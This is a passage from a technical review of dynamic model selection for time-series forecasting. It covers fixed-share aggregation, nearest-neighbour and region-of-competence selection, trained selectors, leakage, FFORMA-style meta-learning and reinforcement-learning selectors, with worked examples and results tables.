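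The guarantee holds for every possible sequence of losses. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part i* (2025) describes the setting as a game against the atmosphere, which tries to make the forecasts as bad as possible. But the guarantee ensures only that the weighted loss will not be much higher than that of the best fixed model. Dynamic selection aims to improve on that model, and the guarantee does not ensure that it will.

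It also does not cover a rule that picks the current leader. Suppose model A's losses are 0, 1, 0, 1 and model B's are 1, 0, 1, 0. Picking whichever model had the lower loss on the previous window gives a loss of 1 on every window after the first, although either model alone averages 0.5.

To follow a changing best model, Herbster and Warmuth proposed the fixed-share rule in 1998. After each exponential update, which gives weights vₖ, it redistributes a small share σ equally:

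wₖ(t + 1) = (1 − σ)vₖ + σ/K

No weight can then fall below σ/K, so a candidate that has done badly for years can recover within a few windows. The rule is competitive with the best sequence of candidates that switches at most *m* times. *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) explains that fixed share is equivalent to exponential weighting over all possible sequences, with starting weights that remove the need to list every sequence.

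The regret bound is larger when the comparison is with the best sequence of models instead of the best fixed model. Ten candidates and exactly five switches over 1,000 windows allow about 5 × 10¹⁸ sequences. If each sequence counts as an expert, the standard bound gives a regret of 147, or 0.15 per window, compared with 0.034 for a fixed model. The bound for sequences therefore guarantees a lower total loss only if the best sequence, chosen in hindsight, has a loss more than about 0.11 per window below that of the best fixed model. Actual regret is often much smaller than either bound.

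Several extensions concern electricity. *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (2012) adapts fixed share to experts that forecast only at certain times. In *Online Aggregation of Unbounded Losses Using Shifting Experts with Confidence* (2018), V'yugin and Trunov combine fixed share with an adaptive learning rate and prove bounds for losses with no upper limit. *Adaptive Dynamic Model Averaging with an Application to House Price Forecasting* (2019) replaces the usual model probabilities with an aggregation rule that has no tuning parameters.

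In a recent test, the gain from combining models depended heavily on which models were in the pool. Drobac, Brégère and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Time Series Dynamics with Sliding-Window Signatures for Online Forecasting*, forecast the French electricity load two days ahead from January 2024 to June 2026. They combined six linear models, or experts, each summarising the last 2, 7, 14, 28, 84 or 168 days of load and temperature, with separate weights for each half-hour of the day. The combined forecast had a root mean squared error of 1,168 megawatts, 7% lower than the 1,257 megawatts from the best single expert for each half-hour, picked in hindsight. The experts' errors had an average correlation of 0.61. With simpler experts, whose errors had a correlation of 0.99, aggregation improved on a single linear model by only 1%. Because the method averages forecasts, some of the 7% may come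 from errors cancelling out rather than from following the best expert.

### Ten windows with one switch

In the table, A has a loss of 1 and B a loss of 3 on each of the first five windows, and the losses then swap. The forecaster learns each loss before making the next forecast and uses A in a tie. The last two columns show the weight on B under exponential weights (γ = 0.5) and fixed share (γ = 0.5, σ = 0.1).

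| Window | Loss of A | Loss of B | Pick, all past losses | Pick, last three losses | Exponential weights, weight on B | Fixed share, weight on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | A | A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | A | A | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | A | A | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | A | A | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | A | A | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | A | A | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | A | A | 0.02 | 0.23 |
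| 8 | 3 | 1 | A | B | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 3 | 1 | A | B | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | A | B | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Mean loss | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

The rule that uses all past losses never switches, because A's total loss is still lower at window 10 (17 against 19). The three-window rule switches at window 8, after two bad forecasts. If each loss became known only three windows later, this rule would switch at window 10, and its mean loss would rise from 1.4 to 1.8.

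Fixed share puts most of its weight on B from window 9, while ordinary exponential weights still give A more weight at the end. The weighted rules' mean losses also include the extra loss from starting with equal weights, while the picking rules happened to start with the right model. If the better model changed every two windows, the three-window rule would pick the worse model on every window from the third onwards, with a loss of 3 each time. Using one model throughout would give an average loss of 2.

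### Similar windows

A model that does well after every disruption may never lead for long enough to be selected on recent losses. Nearest-neighbour selection can still pick it, because an old disruption may resemble the current one. Priebe (2019) reasons in *Dynamic Model Selection for Automated Machine Learning in Time Series* that if the validation data contain similar patterns, the models' performance on them can be a good estimate of how they will perform now.

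The procedure has four steps.

1. Run every candidate on a set of past windows and store each window's inputs together with the candidates' losses.
2. Measure the distance between the current inputs and those of each stored window, for example as the square root of the summed squared differences (Euclidean distance).
3. Take the *K* nearest windows and average each candidate's losses over them, with more weight on closer neighbours.
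4. Forecast with the candidate that has the lowest local average.

Moura and colleagues weight each neighbour by the inverse of its distance and scale the weights to add up to one. For example, three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 get weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. If model A had squared errors of 1, 6 and 9 on these neighbours and model B had 3, 2 and 2, the weighted local errors are about 3.6 for A and 2.6 for B, so the rule picks B. It would have picked A if it had used only the nearest neighbour.

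In their regression experiments, choosing a model by the single nearest neighbour gave a higher error than choosing by the ten nearest on 11 of the 15 datasets, by up to 29%, and a lower error on three. One neighbour's loss is as noisy as one recent loss. Using more neighbours reduces the noise, but the additional ones are less similar to the current case. In time series, windows overlap, so the ten nearest may all come from the same episode, and a single event such as a storm may have determined which model did best on all of them. Requiring a minimum time gap between neighbours avoids this but also brings in less similar ones.

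Windows with the same shape can have different futures. For example, two weeks of bread sales may look the same even though a public holiday follows only one of them. The distance measure can include calendar features, but each added feature makes close matches rarer. The forecaster can find more matches by subtracting each window's average before comparing shapes, so that a busy week can match a quiet one, but the comparison then ignores any effect that the level of sales has on the models' errors.

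Moura and colleagues also tested a measure that ignores the candidates' past errors. It picks the candidate whose prediction for the new case has the smallest weighted squared difference from the neighbours' actual outcomes, which is the candidate closest to their weighted average. This did better than picking by local squared error on 9 of the 15 datasets. On Kinematics, its error was 69% lower than with local errors and 35% lower than that of the plain average of all the models. On Puma32H, its error was more than twice as high as with local errors. The measure works well only where similar inputs lead to similar outcomes.

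### Regions of competence

Nearest-neighbour selection compares whole windows, even when only a few of the values affected the forecast. In 2021 Saadallah, Jakobs and Morik proposed storing only the parts that did. Each model's region of competence is then a collection of short stretches from windows on which it beat the rest of the pool.

Their version for neural networks uses Grad-CAM, a method from image recognition that shows which parts of an input influenced a network. A convolutional network turns its input into feature maps, each of which records how strongly a learned pattern occurs at each position. Saadallah and Jakobs give the steps. The system slides a window over the validation data and computes each network's mean squared error ζ there. It then calculates a weight for each feature map A from the gradient of the error, averaged over the map's *U* positions, and adds up the weighted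 maps:

a = (1/U) Σᵤ ∂ζ/∂Aᵤ

M = max(0, Σ aA)

The stretch where M is large goes into the region. In this formula, M is large where a stronger activation would raise the error. It therefore seems to mark the parts of the input that made the forecast worse, which is an odd way to record a model's competence.

To make a forecast, the system compares the current window with every stored stretch and uses the model associated with the closest one. The stretches differ in length, so it measures distance by dynamic time warping, which can match one value in one sequence to several in the other. The stored stretches also help to explain the choice. In an example from the Lamarr Institute's *Which model should I choose?*, one network's region consisted largely of peaks and another's of valleys, and the system tended to pick the first network at peaks and the second at valleys.

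*Explainable Adaptive Tree-based Model Selection for Time-Series Forecasting* (Jakobs and Saadallah, 2024) presents a version for decision trees and tree ensembles. The system divides the validation data into chunks of 25 values, finds the model with the lowest squared error on each chunk, and forms windows of 15 values within it. TreeSHAP then splits that model's loss on each window into contributions from the 15 inputs, based on how much the loss changes when an input's value becomes known. The system reverses the signs, so that inputs that lowered the loss score highest, and sets scores below 0.01 to zero. It stores every unbroken run of at least three values with nonzero scores. For example, from a window with scores 0, 0.5, 0.3, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.3, it would keep the last three values.

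They tested this on 1,032 series from areas such as tourism, weather and electricity demand, with a pool of 21 tree-based models that forecast one step ahead. They used half of each series for training, a quarter for building the regions and a quarter for testing. The table shows the main methods among the eleven compared, with their average rank by root mean squared error (lower is better).

| Method | Average rank |
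|---|---|
| Regions, updated when the series drifts | 4.13 |
| Regions, updated ten times at fixed intervals | 4.19 |
| One tree-based model for all series | 4.36 |
| Regions, never updated | 4.64 |
| Neural network (CNN-LSTM) | 4.85 |
| Pick by recent errors | 6.31 |
| Pick by the single nearest past window | 6.36 |
| ARIMA | 6.46 |
| Pick by learned predictions of each model's error | 7.03 |

The recent-error and nearest-window rules both ranked well below a single tree-based model used for every window. The method using regions with drift updates ranked above that model, winning on 582 series and losing on 419. The tree-based model was the best across all the series together, so beating it is easier than beating the best fixed model for each series. Ranks also don't measure how much of the headroom the method recovered.

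Small samples may limit the method. Jakobs and Saadallah cut long series to 500 values, which leaves 125 for validation, or five chunks. Each chunk has one winner, so at most five of the 21 models have a region when testing begins, and the system cannot pick the others. Saadallah and Jakobs describe an alternative that clusters similar windows and assigns each cluster to the model with the lowest mean squared error on it, so each assignment can draw on several windows. Another variant averages the models whose regions are closest, so that it doesn't rely on one match.

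### Updates after drift

A region built from old data can become outdated, so both versions watch for drift, meaning a lasting change in the behaviour of the series. They compare the mean of the values since the last update with the mean of the data behind the current regions. The tree version signals drift when the difference exceeds

√(r² ln(2/δ) ÷ 2W)

where *r* is the range of the data, *W* is the number of new values and δ is a constant between 0 and 1. It then builds regions from the new data and adds them to the old ones. The neural version discards the old regions, according to the Lamarr Institute. That removes outdated matches, but it also means that the system has to relearn an old regime if it returns.

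Jakobs and Saadallah set δ to 0.99 to be confident that a drift is real. In the standard form of this bound, however, δ limits the probability of a false alarm, so a high value makes the detector more sensitive. With 50 new values and a range of 4, the detector reports a drift at a difference of 0.34, whereas δ = 0.01 would require 0.92. The bound also assumes independent values, but neighbouring values in a time series usually resemble each other, which makes false alarms even more likely.

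The results don't show clearly whether the updates help. The updated version had the better average rank, but when the two were compared directly, it beat the version without updates on 361 series and lost on 640. It also took an average of 1.39 seconds per series, compared with 0.41 without updates. A detector that monitors the mean can miss changes that matter for selection, such as a rise in volatility or a new weekly pattern, and it can react to a shift that doesn't change the ranking of the models.

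Updates cannot help with the first windows of a regime that has never appeared in the data. The system still picks a model based on the nearest stored stretch, even if the match is poor. With a limit on the distance, it could use a default forecast when no stretch is close enough. In some cases, no model in the pool would work. Priebe notes that some learning algorithms can only predict values within the range of their training data. This applies to ordinary regression trees and forests, so if sales rise far above anything in the training data, every model in a pool of trees and forests will forecast too low.

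## Training a selector to predict which model will do best

The rules in the previous section look up past losses and average them. A trained selector instead learns a function that maps the inputs x to a candidate model, so it can learn patterns that hold across many dissimilar windows. For example, it can learn that model B does better whenever sales have been volatile, regardless of the shape of the last week's sales.

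### From forecasts to training data

To train a selector, the forecaster first fits each candidate model to the early part of the data, uses it to forecast later windows, and computes its loss on each. Any candidate can forecast any past window, so the losses form a complete table, with one row per window and one column per candidate. The forecaster then turns each row into a target for the selector to predict and computes the selector's inputs from values available before the forecast. Finally, the forecaster fits the selector to these pairs of inputs and targets and refits the candidates to all the data. For each new window, the selector then returns a candidate or a set of weights.

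The simplest input to a selector is the raw window, and a neural network can learn patterns from it if there are enough training windows. Summary features, such as the strength of the trend or the correlation between neighbouring values, need less data and allow comparisons between series of different lengths, but they omit patterns they weren't designed to measure. The candidate models' recent errors can reveal a change that the recent values don't show. A selector can also use the candidates' current forecasts, since the choice hardly matters when they agree, but this saves no computation because every candidate has to run on every window.

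### Four targets

Let Lₖ be candidate *k*'s loss on a training window, and pₖ(x) the probability or weight that the selector gives it. The most common target is a hard label, the name of the winner *k*\*. The selector is then a classifier, and training minimises

−log pₖ\*(x)

Green and colleagues train on hard labels. TimeRouter uses a separate classifier for each model to distinguish the inputs on which that model does best from those on which another model does.

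A soft label divides the credit among the candidates according to their losses:

qₖ = exp(−Lₖ/τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(−Lⱼ/τ)

Training minimises −Σₖ qₖ log pₖ(x). The temperature τ controls how sharply the credit falls as the loss grows.

The third option is to predict each candidate's error. The selector produces an estimate êₖ(x) for every candidate, training minimises

Σₖ (Lₖ − êₖ(x))²

and the forecaster uses the candidate with the lowest estimate. With enough data and a flexible enough selector, êₖ(x) approaches the conditional risk Rₖ(x).

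The fourth target is the expected loss of the selector's own choice, if it drew a candidate at random with probabilities pₖ(x):

Σₖ pₖ(x) Lₖ

These targets can lead to different choices. Suppose four past windows have the same inputs. On three of them, model A has a loss of 1.0 and model B a loss of 1.1. On the fourth, A has a loss of 3.0 and B a loss of 1.0. A has the lower loss on three of the four windows, but its average loss is 1.5 and B's is 1.075, so B is the better choice for the next window of this kind.

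| Target | What the selector learns | Pick |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label | A wins with probability 0.75 | A |
| Soft label, τ = 1 | 0.42 for A, 0.58 for B | B |
| Soft label, τ = 0.1 | 0.55 for A, 0.45 for B | A |
| Predicted error | 1.5 for A, 1.075 for B | B |
| Expected loss | All the weight on B | B |

The hard label counts a difference in loss of 0.1 as much as a difference of 2. More data would not correct this, because the classifier has correctly learned how often A wins. The soft label at τ = 1 gives A 0.52 on the three near-ties and only 0.12 on the fourth window. As τ falls, the soft label approaches the hard label. At very high τ, it ranks the candidates by average loss, but the labels are then almost equal (0.499 against 0.501 at τ = 100), so a tiny fitting error can change which model is chosen.

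Predicting errors works here only because training minimises squared deviations, so the selector learns each model's mean loss. A selector that minimises absolute deviations learns the median loss, which is 1.0 for A and 1.1 for B, and picks A. Much of what an error predictor learns may also be irrelevant to the choice. A stormy week raises every candidate's error, and predicting that increase doesn't help choose between them. Subtracting the candidates' average loss from each row before training removes this shared part of the error.

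The expected loss weights each window by what is at stake. If the selector computes its probabilities as a softmax of scores zₖ, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to zₖ is

pₖ (Lₖ − Σⱼ pⱼ Lⱼ)

When the selector starts from equal probabilities, the derivative for A is −0.025 on each near-tie in the example and 0.5 on the fourth window, which is twenty times as large and in the opposite direction. But a few extreme losses, such as scaled errors after a flat stretch, can dominate training. The derivative also shrinks with pₖ, so once a candidate's probability is close to zero, the selector learns little from windows where that candidate does well.

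### Keeping the future out of the training data

Leakage means that training uses information that would not be available when the selector has to choose. It often comes from measuring the candidate models' errors on the data they were trained on. A model that stores every training window and repeats what followed has no error on those windows, so a selector trained on these errors would always pick it. Ordinary models show the same effect in a milder form. Suppose a large tree ensemble has an average error of 0.3 on its training data and 1.2 on new data, while a moving average has an error of 1.0 on both. A selector trained on the training-data errors picks the ensemble everywhere, and its error on new data is 20% higher than the moving average's.

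Overlapping horizons can also inflate the selector's test score. If the forecaster assigns windows to training and testing at random, most test windows have a neighbour in the training data with almost the same values, and the selector can score well by memorising which candidate did best there. To avoid this, the forecaster has to split the data by time and leave a gap between the training and test forecasts. With a horizon of 24 hours and a first test forecast from hour *T*, the last training forecast must start no later than *T* − 24, which excludes the 23 windows in between. The training and test inputs may still overlap, because a forecaster at hour *T* would already know the values they share.

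Blocked prequential evaluation scores candidates only on data later than the data they were fitted to, and still yields losses for most of the training data. Cerqueira, Torgo and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Arbitrage of forecasting experts*. They divide the training data into consecutive blocks of equal size, fit the candidates to the first block, and score them on the second. They then fit the candidates to the first two blocks and score them on the third, and so on. With 1,500 values and ten blocks, each candidate needs nine fits and provides about 1,350 errors. Their forecasts are one step ahead, so the blocks need no gap between them. For longer horizons, every outcome used for fitting has to precede the block on which the candidates are scored.

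The early errors come from candidates trained on very little data. A neural network fitted to 150 values may lose to a moving average that it would beat after 1,500, and the selector then learns a ranking that no longer holds when it is used. A larger first block reduces this problem but leaves fewer errors to learn from. The extra errors still seem worth having. On 33 series of 3,000 values, Cerqueira and colleagues found that selectors trained this way had a better average rank than selectors that began learning only during the test period.

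The selector's own settings, such as τ or a confidence threshold, also need a separate tuning period between training and testing, because tuning them on the test windows uses hindsight.

### Referees and arbiters

The best-known trained selectors date from 2001 to 2022, and most predate large pretrained forecasting models. The earliest, from Ortega, Koppel and Argamon (2001), was developed for classification. *Arbitrating among competing classifiers using learned referees* trains one referee per classifier to describe where that classifier is reliable, then uses the most reliable classifier for each case. This was significantly more accurate than several voting methods. Accuracy rose further when the referees also received intermediate concepts from inside the classifiers, which suggests that the original inputs alone were not enough to fully determine where each classifier was reliable.

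Cerqueira, Torgo and colleagues (2017) brought the idea to forecasting in *Arbitrated Ensemble for Time Series Forecasting*. Each candidate has an arbiter, a random forest that predicts the candidate's absolute error on the next value. In the 2019 version, the arbiters receive the latest 6 to 30 values, depending on the series, and seven statistics computed from them, including the mean, the skewness and a measure of trend. The system first drops the half of the candidates with the highest average error over the last 50 values. It then rescales the predicted errors of the rest so that the lowest becomes 1 and the highest 0, and divides each rescaled value by their sum to get the weights. For example, predicted errors of 2, 3 and 6 become 1, 0.75 and 0, which gives weights of 0.57, 0.43 and 0.

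This rescaling discards the size of the differences. Predicted errors of 2.00, 2.01 and 2.04 give exactly the same weights, although the three candidates are nearly tied. The 2017 version used a softmax, whose weights do depend on the size of the differences, but Cerqueira and colleagues found it did not improve the results.

A final step shifts weight away from redundant candidates. If the past forecasts of the first two candidates in the example have a correlation of 0.9, the system moves a weight of 0.9 × 0.57 × 0.43 = 0.22 from the second to the first. This step reduced the error by more than 1% on eight series and increased it by more than 1% on one.

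The 2019 tests used 50 candidate models of many kinds and 62 series, including water consumption, stock prices and river flows. The system ran 15 times on each series, each time training on half of the series' observations and forecasting the next quarter of them one step at a time. The table counts the series on which the arbitrated ensemble did better or worse than another method. Differences of less than 1% of the plain average's error count as ties.

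| Compared with | Better | Tie | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the candidate with the lowest predicted error | 50 | 11 | 1 |
| Picking the candidate with the lowest recent error | 59 | 2 | 1 |
| One candidate, chosen on the training data | 53 | 6 | 3 |
| Fixed share | 56 | 6 | 0 |
| Random forest trained on the candidates' forecasts | 34 | 16 | 12 |
| Plain average of all candidates | 35 | 24 | 3 |
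| Plain average of the half with the lowest recent errors | 13 | 45 | 4 |

In the first row, using the arbiters to weight the candidates was clearly better than using the same arbiters to pick one. In the last row, dropping the worse half of the pool and averaging the rest, with no trained selector, came within 1% of the full system on 45 of the 62 series. Most of the system's advantage over single candidates therefore seems to come from averaging, with a modest addition from predicting the errors.

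*Drift-Adjusted And Arbitrated Ensemble Framework For Time Series Forecasting* (2020) points out that arbiters' estimates become unreliable when the series slowly changes until its latest values no longer resemble the training data. In the tests by Cerqueira and colleagues, retraining both the candidate models and the arbiters every 100 values gave the best average rank.

### One choice per series

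A forecaster with thousands of short series can train a selector on them, using each series as one training case. *Meta-learning how to forecast time series* (Talagala, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, 2022; first circulated in 2018) presents FFORMS, which computes features of each series and trains a random forest on hard labels to predict the best forecasting method. The heavy computation happens in advance. For a new series, the forecaster computes the features and fits only the method that the forest selects. Talagala and colleagues report that on data from the M-competitions, which are long-running forecasting contests, FFORMS was almost as accurate as the leading methods and much faster.

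Its successor, FFORMA, returns a weight for each candidate model. Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2020) report in *FFORMA* that the method beat a simple combination and all the most popular individual methods, and came second in the M4 competition, which had 100,000 series. *An Accurate and Fully-Automated Ensemble Model for Weekly Time Series Forecasting* (2020) describes the procedure. The forecaster computes features on the early part of each series, fits every candidate to that part, and scores it on the part that follows. Boosted decision trees then learn weights from the features, which number 43 according to *Evaluating State of the Art, Forecasting Ensembles- and Meta-learning Strategies* (2022). For the final forecast, the forecaster recomputes the features on the full series.

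*Improving Accuracy Without Losing Interpretability* (2022) gives FFORMA's training loss as the sum of each candidate's weight times its loss. This is the expected-loss target, the average loss from picking one candidate at random with the weights as probabilities. FFORMA actually uses the weights to average the forecasts, so the training loss doesn't account for errors that cancel in the average. For any fixed features, the training loss is lowest when one candidate has all the weight. The weights stay spread out only because the trees cannot fit every series exactly.

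That accidental spread appears to be useful. *FRANS* (2022) reports that FFORMA was 10% more accurate than the corresponding selection method, and that removing any one candidate reduced accuracy by less than 1%. *FFORMPP* (2019), which predicts each candidate's MASE from the features, shows a similar difference on the M4 data. Picking the candidate with the lowest predicted error gave a MASE of 1.75, and taking the median forecast of the four candidates with the lowest predicted errors gave 1.57. The single pick was slightly better than automatic ARIMA on yearly series (3.37 against 3.40), equal on quarterly ones, and 13% worse on monthly ones.

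Later methods changed the selector's inputs. *Forecasting large collections of time series* (2023) describes one that extracts features from images of the series and another that uses the diversity of the candidates instead. The method in *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation* (Ankile and Krange, 2022) significantly outperformed FFORMA on the M4 data, mainly by using automatically generated features and a more varied pool of candidates.

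FFORMS and FFORMA did much worse in a comparison by Fu, Wu and Boulet (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Dynamic Model Combination for Time Series Forecasting*. Three of the four datasets were long series, so the methods had to choose for each window. The table shows mean absolute errors.

| Dataset | Plain average | Validation-chosen model | FFORMS | FFORMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer temperature | 5.22 | 4.59 | 4.89 | 5.42 |
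| Air temperature | 1.70 | 1.67 | 1.78 | 1.69 |
| Electricity load | 112.65 | 89.09 | 95.03 | 86.93 |
| M4, daily series | 250.39 | 147.61 | 183.90 | 161.52 |

FFORMS did worse than the validation-chosen model on all four datasets, by about 7% on the first three and 25% on the last, M4. FFORMA beat that model only on electricity load, by 2%. Fu and colleagues were proposing a rival method and wrote their own versions of FFORMS and FFORMA, so they had less reason to tune them well. The pools for the first three datasets also contained neural networks instead of the statistical methods FFORMA was built to combine. For transformer temperature, all nine candidates were versions of one network, so a selector had little variety to choose from. On M4, however, the candidates were the same ones Montero-Manso and colleagues used, and both methods still did worse than the validation-chosen model.

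A retailer may care more about costs than about forecast errors, and the selector's training target can be based on costs instead. Suppose each missing loaf costs a bakery 4 in lost profit and goodwill, and each unsold loaf costs 1. A forecast that is 5 loaves too low then costs 20, while one that is 10 too high costs only 10, so the training label should be the model that made the less accurate forecast. *Classification-based model selection in retail demand forecasting* (Ulrich, Jahnke and colleagues, 2022) judged selectors by unequal costs like these, using data from an online grocer. Its classifier learned from how the models had performed in earlier periods with similar demand. The results were promising, but no approach clearly beat the others.

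### Why selectors collapse to one model

Trained selectors often pick the same model on almost every window. Suppose model A wins on 40% of windows and models B and C on 30% each, and the inputs shift these probabilities by at most four percentage points. A's probability then never falls below 36%, and the others never exceed 34%. A classifier that has learned these probabilities perfectly still picks A every time, even though the inputs carry some information about which model will win.

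That decision is right if the margins of victory are about equal, but not if A often wins by a little and occasionally loses by a lot, as in the example with four windows. A selector trained on expected loss can also collapse, but usually to the model with the lowest average loss in training, which is roughly what a careful forecaster would have used anyway.

A common remedy for unequal classes is to give rare winners more weight in training. In the example, this would make the selector pick B wherever B's probability of winning reaches 34%, although A is still more likely to win there. The picks become more varied, but the average loss rises if A and B win by equal margins.

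Collapse can also result from overfitting. Fu and colleagues followed a selector on the transformer data that learned by trial and error instead of from labels. After about three passes through the data, it began to overfit, and it ended up just selecting the model that had been best in training. Most of the methods in their comparison failed to beat the validation-chosen model, which they attribute to the uneven distribution of winners.

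### Five models and 6.3 points of headroom

*When Offline Selectors Cannot Beat the Best Single Model*, from June 2026, examines a failed selector in unusual detail. Its task is classification, not time-series forecasting. Five models use 14 days of a student's activity in an online course to predict whether the student will be inactive for the next 14 days. Each of five repetitions uses 800 cases for training and 200 for testing. To score the models on cases they were not fitted to, the study fits them to three quarters of the training cases, scores them on the remaining quarter, and repeats this until every training case has been scored. This ignores time order, which is more acceptable here than in forecasting because the cases are separate enrolments, not overlapping stretches of one series.

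The main selector is a small neural network trained on hard labels. Its 38 inputs include 28 measures of the student's activity and the five models' own predictions. Its accuracy was 75.2%, one point below the best single model, so it recovered none of the 6.3 points of headroom. The selector trailed the best single model in all 16 combinations of observation and prediction length tested, by 0.7 to 3.8 points. With 8,000 training cases and 2,000 test cases, the two tied at 75.3%.

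The selector beat the model with the highest training-set accuracy, which a practitioner could have picked without hindsight, by 0.6 points with 800 training cases and 0.9 points with 8,000. However, training accuracy overstates how well overfit models perform on new data, so this may have been a weak baseline.

The labels are part of the problem. On 78% of the training cases, at least two models were right, so correctness alone couldn't determine the label. The study gave the label to the model that had assigned the highest probability to the actual outcome. If one model assigns it 99% and another 90%, both are right, but only the more confident one gets the label. Gradient boosting got the label on 33% of the training cases, and a model that combines three of the others got it on 9%. A classifier trained on these labels exaggerated the imbalance, picking gradient boosting on 49% of test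 cases and the combined model on 1%. Yet the combined model had the highest accuracy, alone or tied, in half of the 14 overlapping groups into which the study divided the students.

Matching the oracle's choices more often did little for accuracy. A selector given only the five models' predictions chose the same model as the oracle in 38.6% of test cases and had an accuracy of 74.8%. Using all 38 inputs raised agreement with the oracle by 12 percentage points but accuracy by only 0.4. Adding 13 measures of how much the models' predictions differed raised agreement slightly, but accuracy fell to 74.7%.

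The study attributes the failure mainly to the inputs, because on average only 39% of the ten training cases most similar to a given one had the same label. It concludes that better inputs or new data would help more than further tuning of the selector. The ties weaken this diagnosis, as the study partly acknowledges, because similar cases will often have different labels if the label is close to arbitrary. However, the accuracy measure does not penalise the selector for ties, since picking any model that is right counts as correct. In 8.9% of cases, the selector picked a wrong model when a right one was available, compared with 5.9% for the best single model. Checking whether the models that were right on one case were also right on similar cases would help to show how much of the problem comes from the inputs and how much from the labels.

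## Selectors trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error instead of from labelled examples. At each step it observes a state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. It learns to maximize the total reward over time, usually with less weight on later rewards. The method suits problems in which an action changes what happens next, such as playing chess. In model selection, the action is the choice of a candidate or a set of weights, and the reward measures how well the resulting forecast performed.

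### A table of values for switching models

*Reinforcement Learning based Dynamic Model Selection for Short-Term Load Forecasting* (Feng and Zhang, 2018) forecasts a university campus's electricity load one hour ahead. The pool has ten models: three neural networks, three support vector machines, three versions of gradient boosting and a random forest. Every four hours, the system keeps the four models that did best over the last 72 hours and trains a new agent on those hours. The agent then picks a model for each of the next four hours.

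The state is the model in use, and the action is the model to use next. The reward is the improvement in rank, so a switch from a model that ranks fourth now to one that ranks first an hour later earns 3. The agent keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action *a* in state *s*. All entries start at zero, and after each step the agent updates one of them:

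Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here *r* is the reward, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available in that state. The learning rate α is 0.1 and the discount factor γ is 0.8. Suppose the reward is 3, the current entry is 0.5, and the highest value in the new model's row is 1. The entry becomes 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (3 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.83. At first the agent picks at random so that it tries every switch, and it relies more and more on the table over 100 rounds of training.

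In tests on all of 2015, the system's mean absolute error was 3.23% of load capacity, 39% lower than that of the best candidate, a random forest at 5.27%. Feng and Zhang report an improvement of about 50%, but this is the average reduction relative to all ten candidates, including a neural network with an error of 7.81%. *Reinforced Deterministic and Probabilistic Load Forecasting via Q-Learning Dynamic Model Selection* (Feng, Sun and Zhang, 2019) adds a second agent that picks a probability distribution for the load. On data from a 2014 forecasting competition, this system's error was 1.88%, 39% lower than the best alternative's 3.09%. Neither paper compares the agent with simply picking the model that had the lowest error over the same 72 hours.

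It is hard to see how the agent could do so well, because its state contains only the name of the model in use and nothing about the load, the weather or the time of day. Let ρₖ be model *k*'s average rank over the training hours. If the agent explores at random, the value of switching from *i* to *j* settles at

Q(i, j) = ρᵢ − (1 − γ)ρⱼ + constant

Only ρⱼ depends on the choice, so with a fully trained table the agent would pick the model with the best average rank, whichever model is in use. This amounts to a rolling rule based on ranks. Yet on the day that Feng and Zhang show in detail, the agent used several models and picked the best of the ten in most hours. They explain one bad pick, the fourth-best model at midnight, by the reward of 3 for switching to the best model an hour later. But compared with picking the best model at midnight, this pick lowers the immediate reward by 3 and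 adds only 2.4, after discounting, an hour later.

Fu and colleagues got much weaker results when they adapted the method to other data and replaced the table with a neural network. On all four of their datasets, the adapted method's error was 1 to 12% higher than that of the model chosen by validation.

### Weights from an actor and a critic

Fu and colleagues' method, RLMC (reinforcement learning based model combination), gives every candidate a weight instead of picking one. Its state is the recent values of the series and each candidate's latest loss. One neural network, the actor, turns the state into weights that add up to one. Another, the critic, estimates the total discounted reward that would follow from those weights. Training moves the critic's estimates towards the rewards that occur, and moves the actor's weights in the direction that raises the critic's estimate.

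The reward has two parts, one for the size of the error and one for its rank:

r = c(1 − 2d/9) + (1 − 2q/(N − 1))

The system compares the combined forecast's percentage error with the candidates' errors on the training data and assigns that error to a tenth, from *d* = 0 for the lowest to *d* = 9 for the highest. *N* is the number of candidates, *q* is the number that beat the combined forecast on this window, and *c* sets the balance between the reward's two parts. With *N* = 9, *d* = 1, *q* = 2 and *c* = 1, the reward is 0.78 + 0.5 = 1.28.

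This scale keeps a few extreme errors from dominating training, but it also counts all errors in the highest tenth the same, however large they are. In the earlier example with four windows, the rank part alone would favour model A, which narrowly wins three of them, although model B has the lower average loss.

Three additions make it easier to find good weights. Before reinforcement learning begins, Fu and colleagues train the actor as an ordinary classifier to identify the best candidate. During training, the agent explores mainly around single-model choices, by giving one random candidate a weight of 1 and adding noise to all the weights. (As printed, the formula then divides the weights by their Euclidean length. Weights of 1 and 0.5 become 0.89 and 0.45, which add up to 1.34 and would make the forecast too high.) Finally, the system stores cases with a reward below −1 in an extra buffer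 and draws on it throughout training. In a test on the air-temperature data, exploring around single models contributed most.

The extra buffer helps keep the agent from collapsing to one model, as the neural-network version of Feng and Zhang's method did in the previous section's overfitting case. When one candidate wins most of the time, most of the stored experience favors it, and the agent sees few windows where another would have done better. Replaying the hard cases makes such windows more common in training. But a reward can also be low because of an unpredictable event, and replaying those cases trains the agent on noise.

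The table shows mean absolute errors. M3 is a neural network that weights the candidates without reinforcement learning.

| Dataset | Validation-chosen model | M3 | RLMC | RLMC against validation-chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer temperature | 4.59 | 4.63 | 4.39 | −4.4% |
| Air temperature | 1.67 | 1.66 | 1.47 | −12.0% |
| Electricity load | 89.09 | 86.85 | 88.25 | −0.9% |
| M4, daily series | 147.61 | 148.60 | 145.78 | −1.2% |

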